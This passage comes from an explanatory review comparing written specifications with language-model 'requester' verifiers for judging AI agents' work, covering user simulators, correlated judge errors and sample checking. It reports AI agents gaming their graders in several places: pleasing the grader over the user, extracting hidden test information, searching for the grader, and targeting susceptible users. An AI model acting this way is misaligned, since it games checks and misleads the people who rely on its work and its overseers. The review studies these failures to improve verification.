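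Højmark and colleagues also explain why more training may not stop an agent from trying to please the grader. The usual remedy is to add cases where pleasing the grader and serving the user require different actions. But if the grader judges those cases correctly, an agent that predicts the grader's judgment will still act correctly and earn full reward. If the grader judges them wrongly, training further reinforces pleasing the grader over serving the user.

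### Changing only the simulator

One reply to all this is to use better simulators. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this with people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained several copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was an ordinary language model instructed to act as a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Two other language models, which knew the user's goal, scored each conversation.

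Then 283 people used the assistants to write blog posts, stories or personal statements. Each person saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
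| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people liked it no more than the untrained version. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored almost the same with the role-playing simulator, 88.7, even though people clearly preferred it. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. The gap was about the same with a third simulator, which neither assistant had trained with and which Suh and colleagues had fine-tuned on a separate set of real conversations.

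Giving the role-playing simulator varied personas helped, but fine-tuning the simulator on real conversations helped more. On a benchmark of real requests, the untrained assistant met 51.1% of the items on the graders' checklists. This rose to 53.6% after training with the plain role-playing simulator, 57.7% with varied personas, and 61.5% with the fine-tuned simulator. Using a larger model for the role-playing simulator brought no significant improvement, but with a larger fine-tuned simulator the assistant reached 64.8%. This fits the idea that a stronger assistant has the same bias as a weaker one when it plays a user, while a larger model can learn more from the same real conversations.

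*MIMESIS* also found that a more realistic simulator trained a better agent, but its test users were all simulators too, so the study by Suh and colleagues is stronger evidence. The benefit is still modest. People chose the trained assistant's reply over the untrained one's 58% of the time, and on the benchmark, training with the fine-tuned simulator instead of the plain role-playing one made no significant difference to maths or coding. Because separate judges awarded the scores, the study shows that fine-tuned simulators make better conversation partners for training, but not that they would make better verifiers.

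The fine-tuned simulator also learned from conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it may react unrealistically as training makes the assistant less like those models. Suh and colleagues suggest collecting new conversations with the trained assistant and retraining the simulator on them. This would work, but it would bring back much of the data collection that simulation was supposed to avoid. They also suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only the next few turns. Simulating two turns instead of five would lower the limit on the damage from 15δ to 3δ, according to the formula from Wang and colleagues. But an agent that sees only a turn or two ahead may never learn that a clarifying question helps later.

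### Is a written check easier to exploit?

Agents also exploit written checks, as did the agent that regenerated a benchmark's data instead of storing it. Højmark and colleagues describe other examples. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run on the same software. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, snapshots of o3 searched for the grader in up to a third of attempts.

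A requester model would block some of these shortcuts. If the written criteria ask only for an ordered list, an empty list always passes, but a requester model should reject it because it doesn't serve the purpose of sorting. However, the requester model judges everything the agent writes, so the agent can also raise its score by making the work look better without improving it. Zeng and colleagues use database checks as their reward partly because an agent can learn to hold a convincing conversation without completing the task.

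The results from Yao and colleagues point the same way. They saw the most reward hacking in the story game, where a language model awarded the score, and less in a task scored by fixed rules, but the two tasks differ in many other ways. None of these studies made a fair comparison, which would train the same agent on the same work, once with a written check and once with a requester model. Any broader reading of the evidence would be a guess, so the safer conclusion is that written checks are more exposed to crude shortcuts, and requester models to persuasion and presentation.

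A pass-or-fail check gives the same reward to all work that passes, so in the lease example, training on the written criteria wouldn't favour any of the three summaries. The requester model gives finer scores, and training on those would teach the agent to write the reassuring summary every time. With a more accurate estimate of the requester's intent, the same kind of training would teach it to write the full one.

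Developers can combine the two, but a written check doesn't remove the problem if a simulated user still supplies the conversation, as *LOGIGEN* showed. In *SWE-WhatIf*, a separate judge keeps the simulated user's approval out of the goals, but that approval still affects the burden-adjusted score. Kim and colleagues built that score to compare agents, and an agent trained on it could raise its score by learning what makes the simulated user stop asking.

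## Are the errors harder to see than those of a written specification, and what exposes them?

A requester model's errors may be harder to notice than those of a written specification. The agent and the verifier may also make the same mistake, in which case the verifier would not flag it. A developer who knew about an error, such as a verifier overrating reassurance, could correct it before an agent learned to exploit it.

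### What people can read

A requester can read written criteria before the work starts and object to them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a language model's outputs and writes a check for each one, either as code or as instructions for a language-model judge. Nine people who build products with language models tried it, and five found the model-based checks harder to trust because they could edit the code more easily. Another said they would read about ten lines of code but would rather look at the results of anything longer, so being able to read a specification in advance helps less when it is long.

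A preference-learned judge's assumptions are stored in its weights, where nobody can read them as a list. Some of a prompted judge's assumptions are written in its instructions, but the requester may never see those. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which judges agents that carry out tasks on websites and runs on about 2,000 lines of prompts. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and its designers assume that such a user cares mainly about the "primary intent". Someone who asks for a restaurant table through one booking site, for example, is assumed to usually accept a booking through another. The designers published the system, so a developer can find this assumption, but a diner with credit on the first site would have no reason to look for it.

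A language-model verifier can also explain its verdicts, often persuasively. Rosset and colleagues had people judge 106 attempts at web tasks, then showed them the verifier's verdicts and reasoning. The annotators changed 34 of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, or 16.6%, and 33 of those changes made them agree with the verifier. Many of the changes were probably improvements. For example, one annotator had approved a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions, but changed the verdict after the verifier pointed out a cheaper one in the results. But the study didn't test whether people would reject a wrong verdict that was well argued, so their agreement after reading the verifier's reasoning isn't an independent check.

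Errors in written criteria can also be hard to see, because a reader can check every line and still miss a requirement that was left out. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But an empty list always meets those conditions, because the specification failed to require that every shared element appear in the result.

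An automated test from Lahiri's *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) exposed the omission. The test takes examples with known correct outputs, alters the outputs, and checks whether the specification rejects the altered versions. It needs examples that involve the missing requirement, so for the lease, someone would first have to think of an exit penalty.

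One advantage of a requester model is that people can question it about particular cases. Someone who suspects a problem can show it two lease summaries that differ only in the exit penalty, see which it rates higher and ask why. The written criteria would pass both summaries, which shows that the criteria don't cover the penalty but not what anyone assumed about it.

How hard the errors are to see depends on the verifier's design. The intent model in *SWE-WhatIf* is a list that a requester could read and dispute like any other specification. Errors are hardest to detect when a judge's assumptions exist only in its weights or in a prompt the requester can't see.

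### When the agent and the verifier misread together

Someone needs a reason to start reading or questioning, and a disagreement between the agent and the verifier is an obvious one. Lahiri's example of an ambiguous request is "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or dropping every number that appears more than once (1, 3, 4). A typical language model keeps one copy. If the requester wanted the other result and the verifier reads the request as the agent did, the two agree and the wrong code passes.

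Suppose every request has two possible readings, and the agent and the verifier each choose the wrong one 20% of the time. The agent carries out its reading exactly, and the verifier passes any work that fits its own.

Suppose the model doing the work and the verifier each misread 20% of requests. If their mistakes are independent, both misread 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of requests, and those tasks pass wrongly. They disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of requests, where the verifier rejects bad work half the time and good work the other half. If they always misread the same requests, they never disagree, and 20% of tasks pass wrongly.

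Most real pairs would fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, then

share that pass wrongly = 0.04 + 0.16ρ

share with a disagreement = 0.32 × (1 − ρ)

A developer can count disagreements without involving the requester, and might use the count to estimate how much bad work gets through. The last column of the table shows the estimate the developer would get by assuming that the mistakes were independent and equally common.

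| Correlation between mistakes | Tasks with a disagreement | Tasks that pass wrongly | Developer's estimate of tasks that pass wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 12% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 0% |

As the correlation between the verifier and the agent rises, more bad work passes, but the developer's estimate of how much passes falls. Replacing the verifier with one more similar to the agent would therefore look like an improvement.

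### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models. The link with accuracy held after the researchers controlled for shared companies, so better models from competing companies may not be much more independent.

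Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which could explain much of this. This explanation doesn't help the requester, since a tempting misreading can fool both the agent and the verifier, whatever makes it tempting. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) gives examples closer to misread requests. Models tended to choose the globally dominant meaning of a name, such as the American version over the British one or the film over the radio series, even when the user meant the other. They also ignored details such as "second win" and answered about the first or latest win.

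The correlation ρ in the calculation measures whether mistakes fall on the same cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated it for a panel of nine language-model judges and found an average of 0.39 between pairs. A panel of n judges with an average correlation of ρ carries about as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges, which for this panel is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independent judges would be expected to do this on less than one item in the whole set. For a different panel of ten, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) arrived at 3.51 independent judges, with average correlations between 0.13 and 0.28 in various subsets. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

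If an agent and a verifier had correlations in this range, between 6% and 10% of tasks in the example would wrongly pass, instead of 4%. This is a rough guide, because these studies compared judges with one another on questions with known answers and didn't measure how often an agent and a requester model misread the same request.

Adding more models to the panel is a weak remedy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the vote could not be used to identify which one.

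### Judges that favour related models

A verifier may also be lenient towards an agent built on a related model. This is hard to measure, because a judge that often prefers its own model family's answers may be right that they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families of open-weight models compare the same answers, then checked whether each family's answers got more support from its own judge than from the other three. All four did, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. A simpler measure, which compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, made the strongest family look very biased and the weakest almost unbiased.

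Familiarity may explain part of the effect. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and controlling for this reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%. These models are now old, but *CAREBench* (2026) found modest leniency of the same kind among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models as judges and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no measurable bias either way. A developer would therefore have to measure the bias of the particular judge they use.

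Hiding which model wrote the work is unlikely to help much. In a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and telling the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect. Never letting a judge score a model from its own family, as *CoEval* (2026) does, is a more reliable safeguard. This keeps direct favouritism out of the scores, but a verifier from another company can still interpret "remove duplicates" the same way as the agent.

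### Writing the inferred intent down

A verifier could write out its guesses about the requester and ask the requester to correct them. In the lease example, one guess might be "the summary should reassure your mother, even if that means leaving out penalties". The requester would probably object at once, and would also learn that the lease has a penalty.

*AssumptionMiner* (2026) similarly lists the assumptions a coding model has made and lets the developer edit them. Its benchmark contains 676 assumptions across 180 ambiguous tasks, or nearly four per task, so a developer who had to review them all might start skimming. GPT-4o produced the reference lists, so the benchmark can't show whether the tool finds assumptions that GPT-4o overlooks.

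People may find examples easier to judge than general statements. TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their results differ, and asks the user whether a particular result is right. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a small study with 15 professional developers and short benchmark problems, the share of AI-written code that the developers evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The method depends on the candidates differing, so if they all remove repeats, TiCoder won't ask whether to keep them.

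Written guesses can be wrong too, as the Universal Verifier's designers found early on. One task was to find a concert and then look up songs by the performers. The language models writing the grading checklist added ticket information and links to the event and the songs, none of which the user had requested. Rosset and colleagues call these *phantom criteria*. Because of them, the verifier failed an attempt that scored 5 out of 9 points but would have scored 5 out of 6 on an improved checklist.

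To fix this, the designers tied the criteria to what the task requires and forbade grading on information the user didn't ask for. This removes phantom criteria, but it would also remove a requirement to mention the exit penalty. On a checklist, an invented requirement and a correctly inferred one can look identical, and often only the requester can tell them apart.

Sometimes even the requester can't spot the error, because they haven't yet settled on what they want. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives an invented example in which a manager asks a colleague to look into an account. The colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that this isn't what they needed but can't say what was, and it takes two more exchanges to settle on a short summary for a meeting. A list of inferred criteria would have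 given the manager something to react to, but they might have approved the wrong list.

### Translating the criteria back

Most requesters can't read criteria written in code or formal logic. The tool *claimcheck*, from the software developer Midspiral, translates them back into plain language. It works with Dafny, a programming language that can prove mathematically that a program meets a formal claim. One language model translates the claim into English without seeing the original requirement, and a second compares the translation with the requirement and reports any difference.

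Separating translation from comparison matters because a model that has already been given the requirement may misinterpret a claim as expressing it. The test used 36 pairs of requirements and claims, including eight claims that the developers had deliberately made too weak, too narrow or trivially true. With the two steps separated, the tool was right on 96.3% of pairs over three runs. A single prompt that asked one model to translate and then compare was right on 31 of the 36 pairs (86.1%), and a general coding agent that was given everything at once was right on 25 (69.4%). The last two figures come from one run each, and the general agent also had instructions that didn't suit the task.

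Back-translation can reveal that a formal claim doesn't match the written requirement, for example when an empty list would satisfy a sorting condition, but it can't show whether the requirement matches the intent. Even a perfect translation of the lease criteria would mention only the rent, the term and the deposit. If a judge has no explicit criteria, there is nothing to translate. A developer could ask the judge to describe its standards, but would then have to test whether its verdicts follow the description.

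### Asking or abstaining

In the example with two readings, a verifier that asked the requester whenever it disagreed with the agent would settle every disagreement. If the verifier's and agent's mistakes were independent, it would ask in 32% of tasks and wrongly pass another 4%. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, it would ask in only 16% of tasks but wrongly pass 12%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, propose a way for an agent to decide when to ask. It generates several readings of the user's goal and works out which actions each reading would support. Its total uncertainty about what to do next then splits into two parts:

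H(average over readings) = disagreement between readings + average uncertainty within a reading

H is *entropy*, which is zero when one action is certain and largest when every action is equally likely. If the disagreement between readings is high, the agent asks the user. If it is low but uncertainty remains within the readings, the agent looks for more facts.

The same idea could work in a verifier. Suppose it considers two equally likely readings of the lease request, and the requester would certainly accept the summary under one and certainly reject it under the other. All of the uncertainty (0.69, the natural logarithm of 2) comes from disagreement between the readings, so the verifier should ask the requester which one is right. If the chance of acceptance is instead 50% under each reading because the verifier hasn't read the exit clause, all of the uncertainty is within the readings,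 and the verifier should read the lease.

Asking the user about everything would be wasteful. In 19,022 steps from τ-bench, Li and colleagues found that 89.1% of the missing information was about the outside world and only 10.9% was about what the user wanted. With a small model as the agent, their method raised success by 4.57 percentage points over the best earlier method they tested, but only to 28.17%. They also trained the component that writes the questions with a simulated user that had been given the true goal, so real users may find its questions less useful. The main limit for a verifier is that one model generates all the readings. If that model always interprets "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy, the readings agree and the verifier never sends the user a question.

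Models also tend to go ahead even when they could recognise an ambiguity. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites work in which models often identified an ambiguity when asked about it, but otherwise just answered. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found agents acting on unclear instructions without mentioning the problem, even when the action might be irreversible. For instance, an instruction to "clear" notifications could mean archiving or deleting them.

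The Universal Verifier is meant to discourage agents from guessing when a task leaves out necessary information. An agent that asks for the information passes, while one that guesses fails if the result doesn't match the user's intent. This depends on the verifier detecting the mismatch, so a wrong guess will pass if the verifier makes the same mistake. Lucky guesses also pass, which gives an agent in training some incentive to keep guessing.

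Abstaining on uncertain cases has a similar weakness, because judges can be confident in mistakes they share, even though they tend to be right more often when their stated certainty is high. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at difficult science questions that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models got wrong. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong answer as two of the Claude models more often than chance would predict. The result for the third, Claude Opus 4.7, was not statistically significant, with only 12 shared wrong answers. Average confidence in the shared wrong answers was about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for the Claude models, so a verifier that abstained only below 0.7 would typically have accepted them.

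### Checking samples against real verdicts

Only information from outside the models can reliably expose a mistake they share. Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend using known correct answers to measure the error of each combination of judge and model. For a requester model, the nearest equivalent to a known correct answer is the requester's own verdict on a sample of the work.

Finding rare errors takes large samples. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, an assistant learned to target the 2% of users who were susceptible. If an error affects the same share of requests, the chance that n random checks all miss it is 0.98<sup>n</sup>. This falls below 5% at n = 149, so a developer needs 149 checks for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. If the error affects 0.2% of requests, the developer needs 1,497 checks.

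The requester also has to recognise the error. If they notice it only half the time, the number of checks needed rises from 149 to 299. For an error they can't recognise, such as the missing exit penalty, the requester would need to be shown the relevant facts with the sample.

A developer can also sample separately within groups of users. If an error falls entirely on a group that makes 10% of the requests, it affects 20% of that group's requests, and 14 checks within the group give the same 95% chance of finding it. Sampling each dialect separately would make sense, since simulation estimated agents' success rates much less accurately for some speakers than for others. But the developer has to guess which groups to separate.

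The same arithmetic applies to a written specification if what it omits matters in only 2% of cases. But once someone finds the problem, the specification is easier to fix. They can add the exit penalty to the list of criteria in one line and see that nothing else on the list has changed. Retraining a preference-learned judge to account for penalties could change its other verdicts, so the developer would have to check those again.

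Few people will grade 149 outputs just to check a verifier. Some of the practitioners who tried EvalGen stopped after 10, which gives an 18% chance of seeing an error that affects 2% of cases. EvalGen used their grades to choose between versions of each check, then reported how often the chosen checks caught outputs the participants had rejected and how often they failed outputs the participants had approved. When asked whether the checks matched their grades, participants gave scores from 1 to 6 out of 7, with an average of 3.8.

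The scores were low partly because people were still working out their own criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Participants were judging lists of names that a model had extracted from tweets. Some added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Two at first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they decided it was enough if most items were proper nouns. One person gave a bad grade to an output they didn't believe was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

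When a verifier contradicts someone's earlier verdict, the verifier may be wrong or the person may have changed their mind. Developers could ask people to grade a few old outputs again to see how much of the disagreement comes from this drift in judgment. Drift also affects written criteria and the list of inferred intents that a requester approves before the work begins, so the requester needs a chance to revise that list afterwards.

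### Keeping the written specification as a minimum

A developer can also require work to pass both the written criteria and the requester model. In the duplicate-removal example, the requester could supply one test requiring that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 become 1, 3, 4. Because the test came from the requester, it would reject the wrong code even if the agent and the verifier had both misread the request. A test written by a language model from the same request might repeat the misreading.

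Using the written criteria as a minimum doesn't catch problems those criteria leave out. All three lease summaries meet them, so the requester model would still choose the reassuring one. A badly chosen minimum can also reject good work, as the database check in τ-bench may have done when customers considered the agent successful.

It therefore suits requirements that the requester would never give up. The practitioners who used EvalGen similarly preferred code for checking formats, counts and required phrases, and one explained that some criteria "must absolutely pass" while others could sometimes fail. The minimum can also grow over time. In TiCoder, the tests that a user approves remain in place to check later versions of the code. Similarly, once a requester has learned about exit penalties, they can add a rule that every lease summary must state the cost of leaving early. A summary that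 omits it would then fail, however reassuring the rest is.
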